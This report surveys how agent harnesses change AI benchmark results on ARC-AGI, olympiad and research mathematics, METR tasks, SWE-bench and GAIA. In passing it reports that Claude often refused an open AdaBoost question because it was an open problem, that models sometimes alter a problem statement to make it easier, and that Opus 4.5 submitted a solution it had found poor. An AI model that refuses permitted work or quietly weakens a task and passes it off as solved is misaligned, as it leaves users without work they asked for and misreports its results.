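Plain GPT-5.2 Pro soon matched Poetiq's score, but harness developers moved ahead again. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports a verified score of 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle, compared with 54.2% at $15.72 for GPT-5.2 Pro. This compares a complete system with a separately tested model, so it does not isolate the effect of the harness. The test conditions may also have lowered Land's score, because ARC Prize kept the semi-private puzzles secret by using a mode of OpenAI's service that stores no data and disables tool calls.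 With tools, the same system scored 76.1% on the public puzzles.

### From under 1% to 36% in a day

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led the official leaderboard with 0.50%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. ARC Prize ran every model in a minimal harness, now called the standard harness. It gives the model a short prompt and the state of the game, carries the model's visible reply forward to the next turn, and offers no tools for writing notes to a file or running code.

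Within a day, the company Symbolica published a score of 36.08% with the same model in *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Its harness completed 113 of 182 levels and 7 of the 25 public games for $1,005. Even at a higher reasoning setting, plain Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% on those games, and it cost $8,900. In Symbolica's harness, a main agent delegates to subagents that explore the game, form theories, test them and carry out solutions. All the agents write to a shared memory.

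Nobody has verified the score, and Symbolica's agent performed very unevenly across games, scoring 97.6% on one and 0.22% on another. The comparison also provides little evidence about overhang, because plain Opus 4.6 was far from the best available setup. When Anthropic released the model, programmers were already running it in Claude Code, with files and a command line.

### PRO-LONG's searchable log

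In a later study, *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) used ordinary coding agents as the baseline, running OpenAI's models in Codex and Anthropic's in Claude Code. They then added only a log. After every action, the harness writes the action, the model's short plan and the new board to a text file, and it never summarizes or deletes anything. The file can grow past 320,000 lines, far more than fits in a context window, but the model can search it or run Python programs on it.

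On the public games, with at most 500 actions per game, GPT-5.5 averaged 24.0% without the log and 41.2% with it. The average gain across the three main models was 18 points. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43% in the standard harness. That score comes from the semi-private games, so it isn't exactly comparable, but most of the difference between 0.43% and 41.2% must come from using a coding agent, with or without the log. Codex already existed when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, so only the gain from the log, about 17 points, could count as overhang.

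Fox and colleagues also varied the tools that GPT-5.5 could use on the log:

| Tools | Score |
|---|---|
| Reading files | 23.1% |
| Reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| All of these, plus writing and editing files | 41.2% |

Most of the gain came from Python, and a model that could only read the complete log benefited little from it. With Python, the model could compare thousands of old boards, or rebuild the game as a program and check that program against the log. In a game called m0r0, where the player steers two blocks through a maze, the agent wrote such a program without being prompted and used it to find routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs, while the agent without a log averaged 34.2%. The log made little difference in games where the current board already shows most of the rules.

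The agent without a log could still write its own notes, and it spent 59% of its tool calls managing files. When the researchers wiped the files before every call, its score fell by 4 points, but the agent with the log was almost unaffected. When they made Codex compact its history at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, only the agent without the log scored lower.

Opus 4.6 scored 42.4% with the log, the best public result for that model. Fox and colleagues rescored Symbolica's run under the benchmark's current rules and got 39.0%, so later harness work had added only about 3 points to the first day's result. Fable 5, a newer model, scored 94.6% with the log at a cost of $1,500, with a limit of 2,000 actions. Fox and colleagues highlight a figure of 97.4%, but it takes the better of two runs on each game, which a player can't do without first learning both scores.

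### Continual Harness and the saving of actions

The log stores raw history, which the model has to analyse again each time. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) describes a harness that stores conclusions instead. The model can edit its own instructions, a memory of facts and guesses, a set of subagents, and a library of short Python routines for playing the game. In a separate call, a model periodically rereads the history and corrects all four.

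With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Continual Harness scored 20.54% on the public games for $774. Karten's team also tested the same model with a comparable prompt in Hermes, another harness that can save skills, where it scored 8.25% for $5,674.

Hermes completed 70 levels and Continual Harness completed 64, so Hermes would have come out slightly ahead if the benchmark had counted only completed levels. It scored lower because it used far more actions. On the levels it completed, Continual Harness averaged 1.48 times as many actions as people, while Hermes averaged 15.3 times as many. By the formula above, a level finished at those rates is worth about 46% for Continual Harness and 0.4% for Hermes.

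Karten attributes the saving to reuse, since 62% of Continual Harness's actions came from saved routines. Hermes repeatedly wrote similar programs and almost never saved them. The harnesses also had different stopping rules. Continual Harness stopped playing a game if it used more than five times the human number of actions on a level or spent more than $100, while Hermes could continue to 10,000 actions. This probably explains some of the difference in cost, but it explains little of the difference in score, because a level that takes more than five times the human number of actions earns less than 4%.

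### Two settings that tripled a score

Symbolica, Fox and Karten all added to the model's harness, but OpenAI found in July 2026 that the standard harness had been taking something away from the model. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, and OpenAI's researchers wanted to know why a model that had solved open problems in mathematics was so bad at puzzle games.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives two reasons the model scored lower with the standard harness. First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. On the next turn, the model had its past moves and short notes but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again. Second, the harness deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model gradually lost its record of the game as well.

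OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. One keeps the model's private reasoning in the history, and the other compacts old history instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as many output tokens. It thought for less time before each action because it no longer had to start over, and it learned more from one level to the next. OpenAI estimates from game records that the average human tester scored 48%.

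Neither setting contains any information about the games, so the gain comes from ability the model already had. But the 25 points are better described as an elicitation gap in a public test than as overhang in the strict sense. Both settings were part of OpenAI's own products, and ordinary Codex users had them before OpenAI's researchers looked into the benchmark. OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two settings, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

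### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize repeated the comparison itself with OpenAI's next major model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On the semi-private games, the model's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, a second harness that keeps the private reasoning and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gain in points |
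|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 | 61.5 |

In the Provider Adapter, the reasoning setting had little effect on Astra's score. Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning switched off, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. On the games Astra solved in both harnesses at the same setting, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

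With the standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning. One plausible explanation is that with no reasoning, the model does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps, while with low reasoning it thinks in private, and the harness discards that text. ARC Prize did not test this explanation, but it would fit OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra partly made up for the missing reasoning by writing very dense notes. It invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" to record an ordered series of moves. With these notes, it scored 62.7% at maximum effort, far higher than earlier models had scored in the same harness.

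Even the cheaper adapter runs cost more than $300 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. But at maximum effort in the adapter, Astra used about half as many actions as the human baseline on average and beat that baseline on 96% of levels.

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% in the one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The gap between the best scores in the two harnesses had shrunk from 37 points to 30. Because the newer model reached the maximum score in the adapted harness, the smaller gap isn't evidence that it benefits less from a good harness.

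### Whether the gains hold on unseen games

All the large ARC-AGI-3 gains described above come from the public games, except those in ARC Prize's own tests of Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the private ones for both people and AI. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in the standard harness are consistent with this, at 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. But in its testing policy as of November 2026, ARC Prize describes the public games as harder and expects models to score higher on the semi-private ones. The policy doesn't explain the reversal.

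Whichever account is right, a difference in difficulty can't have produced the gains that Fox, Karten and OpenAI measured, because each of them tested both harnesses on the same games. It does make comparisons across the two sets unreliable. For example, Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares Claude Opus 5's score of 99.95% on 25 games, in a harness modelled on PRO-LONG, with the model's official 30.16%. The official score comes from the semi-private games, so the 70-point difference reflects a change of games as well as a change of harness.

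Overfitting is a more serious problem, because a developer who has played the public games can tailor a harness to them. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. It also paid researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game, BP35. ARC Prize concluded that gains on familiar games don't transfer to new ones.

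That conclusion may be too strong, because BP35 might have been too hard for Opus 4.6 in any harness. Opus 4.6 also scored only 0.22% on BP35 in Symbolica's harness, whereas Opus 5 completed every level of the 25 games in the Strands harness. We can't tell from a failure on one game whether the harness was too narrow or the model was too weak.

The harnesses also differ in how much information about the benchmark they include. WorldModeler, a competitor of PRO-LONG, has a prompt of about 600 lines that tells the model to build and update a simulator of each game. PRO-LONG's prompt is about 30 lines. With GPT-5.5, WorldModeler scored 45.1%, about 4 points more than PRO-LONG. The log also helped in NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game. Over five attempts, GPT-5.6's best result averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. This is what we would expect from a general method, although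 NetHack and the benchmark's games all use grids and turns.

The best evidence is ARC Prize's test of Astra. OpenAI could not have adapted the two settings to the semi-private games, yet they raised the score on those games by more than 35 points at every effort level. This is evidence that the two settings together help on unfamiliar tasks, but it is not direct evidence for Symbolica's subagents or Karten's saved routines, which ARC Prize has not tested on hidden games.

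Newer models may also have been trained on the puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's usual code for colours, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. Fox and colleagues note that two of the models they used came out after ARC-AGI-3. Such training would raise scores in every harness, but it could also make a harness look better than it is if the model needs that harness's tools to apply what it learned.

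### The dispute over the standard harness

ARC Prize wants its scores to measure how well a model handles problems that nobody has prepared it for. Its human testers worked on the puzzles without training, advice or tools. ARC Prize believes that a truly general AI should be able to do the same, and that a score achieved with a harness built for the benchmark reflects the intelligence of the person who built the harness. Using a single minimal harness also lets readers compare models from different companies under the same conditions.

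*ARC-AGI-3* also predicts that if a harness idea is general enough, developers will eventually build it into the model or the service around it, where it will count in the official score. ARC Prize cites step-by-step reasoning as a precedent. It began as a way of prompting GPT-3, and OpenAI later trained it into o1.

OpenAI replied that benchmark results always depend on the choice of settings, prompts and history as well as the model, and that the standard harness reflected choices few real users would make. OpenAI's models learn in training to rely on their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards it tests them under conditions they were not built for. OpenAI recommended that anyone comparing models use the same settings as its products.

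Chollet conceded part of this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can switch on. Chollet thought companies could use different settings, even though this might make comparisons less equal, as long as the tester reports the settings and the cost.

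OpenAI has the better argument about what people can do with its models. Neither retained reasoning nor compaction tells a model how to solve the puzzles, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only about a third as high on the public games with neither as it did with both. The standard harness also hurts a model that keeps its plans in private reasoning much more than one that keeps them in visible notes. But ARC Prize has a reason to keep the old test too. If each company chose its own setup, nobody could tell whether a higher score came from a better model or a better harness, and the standard scores did show real progress between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra.

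ARC Prize now publishes both scores, each labelled with its harness, but readers still mix them up. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score in its opening summary, and many reports compare it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had done the same. The 7.8% came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. About 55 points of the apparent 92-point improvement therefore came from the newer model, and the other 37 from the change of harness.

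## Mathematics: solving and checking loops around public models

Greenblatt's harness could test thousands of programs against the examples in each ARC puzzle. A mathematical proof has no such examples to test against, but a reader can check it line by line even if they couldn't have come up with it. Harness developers have therefore had models write a proof, then repeatedly look for faults and correct them.

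The best-known case comes from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where school students have nine hours over two days to prove six new results. An unreleased OpenAI model solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. The same month, Huang and Yang (2025) reported in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* that they had also solved five by running Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model on sale before the contest, in a loop.

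### The loop step by step

```
1. Solve:    write a complete proof, or only the partial results
             that can be proved
2. Improve:  reread the draft and continue working on it
3. Check:    go through the proof and list every fault
4. Review:   delete any fault on the list that isn't one (optional)
5. Correct:  revise the proof using the list, then return to step 3
6. Decide:   accept a proof that passes five checks in a row;
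             discard it if serious faults remain
```

The same model does every step, without web search, code or other tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, and it almost always reached that limit in step 1. Most of the resulting drafts were poor. Step 2 gives the model up to another 32,768 tokens, and Huang and Yang saw clear improvement there.

The checker's prompt instructs it not to repair anything. It sorts faults into critical errors, which break the logic of the proof, and justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete. When it finds a gap, it assumes the step's conclusion is true and checks the rest of the proof. Huang and Yang found that it seldom missed critical errors but often flagged steps that a mathematician would accept, so the loop includes a review of the faults it lists.

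According to *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper that later tested the published code, the harness ends a run after 30 rounds or ten failed checks in a row, and can make up to 100 separate runs per problem.

The general prompts contain no mathematics that would help with a particular problem, so most of the gain should come from ability the model already had. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* makes a similar point about that year's olympiad results in general. Models available in March 2025 already seemed to have much of the ability these problems require, and small improvements would probably be enough to bring it out.

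### The score, the grading and the cost

Huang and Yang later got five complete solutions with Grok 4 and GPT-5 as well, worth 35 of the 42 points (83%). They compared this with results from *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), where each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and chose one by judging a knockout tournament between them. GPT-5 scored 38.1% this way and Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.6%. Huang and Yang give 21.4% for Grok 4, but the table in *MathArena* lists 5 of 42 points, or 11.9%. One of the *MathArena* judges estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without the tournament.

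Different people graded the two sets of proofs. In the *MathArena* test, two human judges marked each proof without knowing which model had written it. Huang and Yang published their proofs in full but reported no independent grading.

The first solutions to two of the problems also depended on hints. Huang and Yang had told Gemini 2.5 Pro to try induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. They later removed the hints, changed nothing else and solved both problems again, using more compute. None of the three models solved Problem 6, which is about covering a grid with tiles. Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempt relied on the false assumption that every tile lies wholly on one side of the uncovered squares. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reports that the problem was still difficult for Google's newer Gemini 3 models in a similar loop.

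Huang and Yang gave no dollar cost. Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, ran the loop with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a different set of olympiad problems and estimated a cost of about $372 per problem for all 100 runs, with a theoretical maximum of $1,920. A problem solved on the first run would therefore cost about $4. Choosing the best of 32 proofs cost about $108 for all six IMO problems, or $18 each. On a hard problem, the loop may have used about 20 times as much computation as the best-of-32 method it beat, so the gap between 32% and 83% doesn't measure the loop's design alone.

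### Tests by other people

*MathArena* ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students. The loop scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 contestants, while the model alone scored 57.7%, which would have been 92nd. This is better evidence than the IMO result, because other people ran the test and the contest took place after Huang and Yang had released their code.

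Google DeepMind's researchers found much less. They ran the loop on 60 olympiad-style problems, and human experts graded the proofs.

| Problem set | Number of problems | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | In the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 30 | 55.2% | 69.5% |
| Advanced | 30 | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| – from the 2025 US olympiad | 6 | 33.3% | 52.4% |
| – from the 2024 IMO, modified | 6 | 7.1% | 19.1% |
| – newly written | 18 | 15.9% | 17.5% |

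On the newly written problems, the loop added 2 points out of a possible 126. The loop had an advantage in this comparison, because the model alone got only one attempt at each problem. The results suggest that the loop helps most when the model is already close to a proof. They also give reason to doubt that solving five IMO problems is typical of what the loop can do.

### When the checker shares the solver's mistake

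The loop failed on the advanced problems mainly by accepting wrong proofs. Dang and colleagues report that for 28 of the 30 problems in DeepMind's test, the loop returned a proof that had passed all five checks, but most of these proofs were completely wrong.

Dang and colleagues examined one such case from their own run of the loop. The proof contained two partial results and lines acknowledging that it was incomplete. The checker confirmed that the partial results were right and passed the proof, even though the proof did not solve the problem. The proof passed six of 20 further checks, but it never passed after the researchers deleted those lines.

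Requiring a proof to pass five checks gives less protection when the harness makes many runs. A wrong proof that passes 30% of checks will pass five independent checks about once in 400 tries. But if each of 100 runs ends with such a proof, the chance that the harness accepts at least one and returns it as the answer is about 22%. This may be why Dang and colleagues saw only one false acceptance in a single run over the 30 problems, with 15 problems left unanswered. They also used an automatic grader, which can miss errors that human experts find.

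A checker may also be unable to tell how far a wrong proof is from a right one. It can find a gap without being able to fill it, so it can't tell whether the gap is a slip or the whole difficulty of the problem. If the solver keeps revising in response to the checker, it may produce a proof that has no visible faults but still contains the same fatal flaw. Dang and colleagues call this a cognitive well.

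Their harness turns the doubtful step of the proof into a separate problem. New calls to the model, which are not given the original proof, try to prove both the step and its opposite. If they prove the opposite, the solver gets feedback that its approach is wrong. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this harness scored 55% on the advanced problems. Without the separate problems, it scored 34.3%, even though the researchers let it use as many tokens on every problem as the full version had used on the hardest one. This is good evidence that the harness's design matters as well as the number of tokens it uses.

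Hiding the original proof may matter less than they suggest. Of 73 of these separate problems, the model settled 30 in isolation and 25 when the prompt included earlier attempts at the full problem. With those attempts in the prompt, it failed on 20 of the 30 but must have settled 15 others that it had failed on in isolation. The net difference of five could easily be due to chance.

They also made the checker stricter. On 1,000 human-graded proofs, it passed 17% of the bad ones, while DeepMind's automatic grader passed 32% even with a reference solution. The stricter checker also rejected 26% of the good proofs, compared with 6% for DeepMind's grader. That trade-off is reasonable in a loop, because rejecting a good proof leads to another round, while accepting a bad one ends the search.

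Under expert grading, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored more than twice as high in this harness as in Huang and Yang's, at about a tenth of the cost. Much of that difference is probably overhang, since the newer harness appeared in February 2026, months after the model's release. Other models gained even more under automatic grading. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 23.8% in a single call to 85.7%, and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 15.2% to 66.7%.

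### Checking with Lean

Lean is a language for writing proofs precisely enough that a small program can check every step. When a harness uses Lean to check proofs, a persuasive but wrong argument fails no matter how many times the harness submits it, and nobody has to read the failed attempts.

Errors can still enter through the statement of the problem. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that a valid proof of a mistranslated or weakened statement doesn't settle the original conjecture. The original may also be unclear. Problem 728, from a public list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, was vaguely worded. An early solution settled one reading of it, but *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that it was uncertain whether Erdős had meant that reading.

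A reliable checker may also leave less for the rest of the harness to do. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 open conjectures about number sequences, all written in Lean. With a minimal set of tools and $50 per attempt, the models resolved 147. On a random subset of 100, the best model resolved 44 at $200 per attempt. Neither more sophisticated agent loops nor access to 476,000 research papers raised the score. Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention before, so the results are better evidence of how models perform when checking is easy and reliable than of how they perform on hard mathematics.

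### New mathematics from released models

Many of the best-known results of 2026 came from models that were unreleased at the time. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists several, including an internal OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture and OpenAI's solutions to ten open problems, published before it released Astra. Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia, which solved four open Erdős problems, ran on an unreleased version of Gemini Deep Think. These results show what new weights can do, so they are not evidence of overhang.

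The best evidence from outside users concerns AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. Researchers had asked for more than a decade whether it always settles into a repeating cycle. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) first tried putting the question to GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Deep Think in a single prompt, which failed. GPT-5.4 Pro made the most sophisticated attempts, Claude often refused because it recognized the problem as open, and Gemini often produced flawed solutions whose errors all three models could spot immediately. Urging the models to continue in the same conversation did not help. A more careful workflow using released models then produced a counterexample, although people reviewed the work along the way and so supplied some of the judgment.

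Other outsiders worked without an elaborate harness. In April 2026, Liam Price submitted a solution to Erdős Problem 1196 that came from working with GPT-5.4 Pro. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), Price and seven others, including Terence Tao, then expanded the main idea into a cleaner proof of a related Erdős conjecture. This is strong evidence of unused ability in a released model, but it provides little evidence about harnesses. In *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026), Claude supplied the ideas, proofs and checking code. The human author was in effect part of the harness, choosing the problems, running every computation and catching a substantial number of errors.

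Two open-source systems give a better idea of how often attempts fail than single successes do. Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026) ran *Bolzano*, which combines several provers with a checker, on about 3,800 open problems from research papers without human guidance. It solved about 200 (5%). Four of its answers were to questions from papers at STOC 2026, a leading computer science conference, and those papers' authors confirmed them. *QED* (2026) describes a similar system that solved five research problems. In a test with GPT-5.5, its checker accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs. The system also checks word for word that the problem statement hasn't changed, because models sometimes alter a problem to make it easier.

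AI models have so far solved few of the harder problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five models $300 per problem to work on 68 open Erdős problems, chosen in advance for their interest and difficulty, and required formally verified solutions. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Some apparent discoveries also turn out to be old. After an AI solved Erdős Problem 397, people found that the problem had appeared in a 2012 Chinese team selection test.

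### Newer models without the loop

By the 2026 IMO, public models could reach a gold-medal score without a solving and checking loop. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), a test by the coding-agent company Cline, gave eight models only the problem, an instruction to submit their best solution and a tool for submitting it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 out of 42 for $3.23, and Claude Fable 5 scored 41 for $17.20. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 for 12 cents, one point above the gold cutoff.

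These scores are somewhat generous. Cline made several attempts with each model and kept the best score on each problem, and other AI models did the grading. The prices cover only the best runs. The generous scoring matters most for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which would have missed gold with two fewer points. For the strongest models, the change since 2025 is too large for lenient scoring to explain. The most likely cause is that they now do much of the checking and correcting within their own reasoning.

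On research problems, an outside check can still help. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a ten-problem test on which the best entry, a harness built by academics in Zurich and Aarhus, solved six or seven. The harness ran a ChatGPT model that could consult other companies' models, including Claude and Gemini, when it got stuck. Checkers from other companies are less likely to share the solver's mistakes, but they add to the cost, which reached almost $1,000 in some cases, according to the article.

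## When a better harness adds little, and whether stronger models gain less

The best public models no longer need a loop of solving and checking to reach gold-medal scores at the mathematical olympiad. In some agent tests, too, a more elaborate harness hardly changed a model's score. Other tests found gaps of 30 points or more between harnesses, sometimes with the same models.

### METR's two experiments

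METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models work on their own, published one of the first controlled tests in March 2024. It ran several agents on 195 tasks it had not used to develop them, such as repairing a faulty server, copying a simple web game and answering hard science questions. Each agent could use 500,000 tokens per task, and scores had stopped rising by that limit.

METR first tested two versions of GPT-4 in the same basic harness. The version from before OpenAI trained the model to follow instructions solved 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version solved 30%. METR then kept the June version and improved the harness, switching to OpenAI's own format for tool calls and adding tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. In the final harness, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a copy of GPT-4 that METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions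 chose one. The score rose from 30% to 38%.

The 8-point gain was not statistically significant. Each score has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so if the errors are independent, the true gain could be from about zero to 16 points. Even 16 points would be well below the 25-point gain from OpenAI's training. Two public harnesses, AutoGPT and a version of the standard ReAct loop, did worse than METR's basic one with the same model.

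The comparison may exaggerate the effect of training, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the untrained GPT-4. It may also understate what harness work can do, since METR left out many known techniques.

In February 2026, METR tested commercial harnesses. Its main measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model completes tasks of that length half the time. METR normally uses two harnesses of its own. ReAct is a simple loop, while Triframe uses subagents to give advice, propose several actions and rate them, then carries out the highest-rated one. Some readers doubted the results from these harnesses because Anthropic and OpenAI had put far more engineering into Claude Code and Codex.

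METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with its existing measurements in ReAct and Triframe. It resampled the results many times to see how much of any difference could be chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what you'd expect if the two were equally good. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so if anything it did slightly worse. Raising the token limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its time horizon.

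Judging by the run records, one reason may be that METR's agents work alone, whereas people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check the work as it goes along. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered further help, although there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan, discovered at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

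METR didn't test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for coding agents, which might have suited Codex better. The METR researcher doubted that using it would more than double the time horizon, but the gain could still be substantial.

### Small differences in score, large differences in cost

A test on more tasks also found small differences between harnesses. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired a widely used set of programming tasks and discarded those they could not fix, leaving 642. They then ran three open-weight models, at their highest reasoning settings, in mini-SWE-agent and in two harnesses with separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, Pi and OpenCode.

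| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The harness accounted for 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model for 2.7% and the task for 32%. Most of the rest was variation from run to run. The 0.3% makes harnesses look almost irrelevant, but it is easy to misread. A single run either passes or fails, so its outcome varies a great deal for reasons that average out over hundreds of tasks. Converting the share into percentage points gives a better idea of its size:

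```
average success rate                          ≈ 0.94
variance of one pass-or-fail outcome          = 0.94 × 0.06 ≈ 0.056
part due to the harness                       = 0.0029 × 0.056 ≈ 0.00016
typical distance of a harness from the mean   = √0.00016 ≈ 0.013
```

The typical harness was therefore about 1.3 points above or below the average, and the typical model was about 4 points above or below it. If one harness solved 40% of a set of tasks and another 50%, the difference would account for only 1% of the variance.

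The scores were also close to the maximum, which left little room for improvement. Dan and colleagues picked out 51 tasks that several families of models tended to fail. GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 of these in every harness. Only Inkling, the weakest of the three models, showed a large difference between harnesses, solving 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode.

The choice of harness had more effect on cost than on success rates. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi. In the study by Vats and Golev, costs differed by up to a factor of 40, but all except the largest difference in success rates could have been due to chance. The harness also influenced how runs failed. Runs in Goose failed mainly because of faulty reasoning, those in OpenHands because of poor checking and turn limits, and those in OpenCode because they idled until time ran out. Both models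 showed the same pattern, so switching harnesses may change the kind of failure without reducing the number.

An average over several models can hide a large effect on one of them. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models in five harnesses on compliance with banking rules. Averaged across the models, compliance ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1% depending on the harness. But one model, qwen3.8-flash-next, handled 93.6% of cases correctly when the harness added a reviewer and 82.1% when the model had to search for the bank's policy. It ranked first of the four models with the reviewer and last with search. For deepseek-v4.1-flash, the harness made no detectable difference.

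### The 34-point gaps on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Some of the largest gaps are on HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a random sample of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in HAL's generalist harness, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. The gap was wider for some older models. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its low reasoning setting, scored 54% in SWE-agent and 6% in the generalist harness, and o3 scored 46% and zero. With 50 tasks and one run each, a gap of 34 points has a margin of error of about 18 points, so chance cannot explain it.

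A fault in how the generalist harness worked with certain models probably explains these gaps. o3 solved none of the tasks in a run that cost $586, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than Sonnet 4.5, solved 44% of them in the same harness for $65. A lack of advanced features would not be enough to explain the gaps, because mini-SWE-agent has hardly any and the older Sonnet 4 scored 65% in it on the full benchmark. The gaps are good evidence that a harness can severely limit a model's performance, but they do not show how much a new harness could improve on an existing one that works properly.

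### Starace's comparison on GAIA

Starace designed a cleaner test, and its registered predictions included that stronger models would depend less on the harness. It used GAIA's two easier levels, which have 53 and 86 questions. The basic harness was a ReAct loop. The second split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the rater could send it back for another round. In the third, the model wrote a plan without using tools, then carried it out from a fresh prompt.

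The table shows accuracy on the harder of the two levels, leaving out attempts affected by a software defect.

| Model | Basic loop | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

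On the easier level, the results for Anthropic's models matched the prediction. The gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder level, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the most capable of the three models, had the largest gap. Starace concluded that better models will not necessarily make the choice of harness less important.

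The 28-point gap for Opus on the harder level leaves out attempts that a defect cut short. Partway through the study, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its own software library could not read, which ended 314 attempts early. Nearly all the affected Opus attempts were in the two more elaborate harnesses. The gap would be 14 points if they all counted as failures and about 31 if they had all succeeded. The error arose in attempts long enough for the harness to have removed old web addresses from the history, so the questions were probably harder than average. Leaving these attempts out therefore probably makes the elaborate harnesses look somewhat too good.

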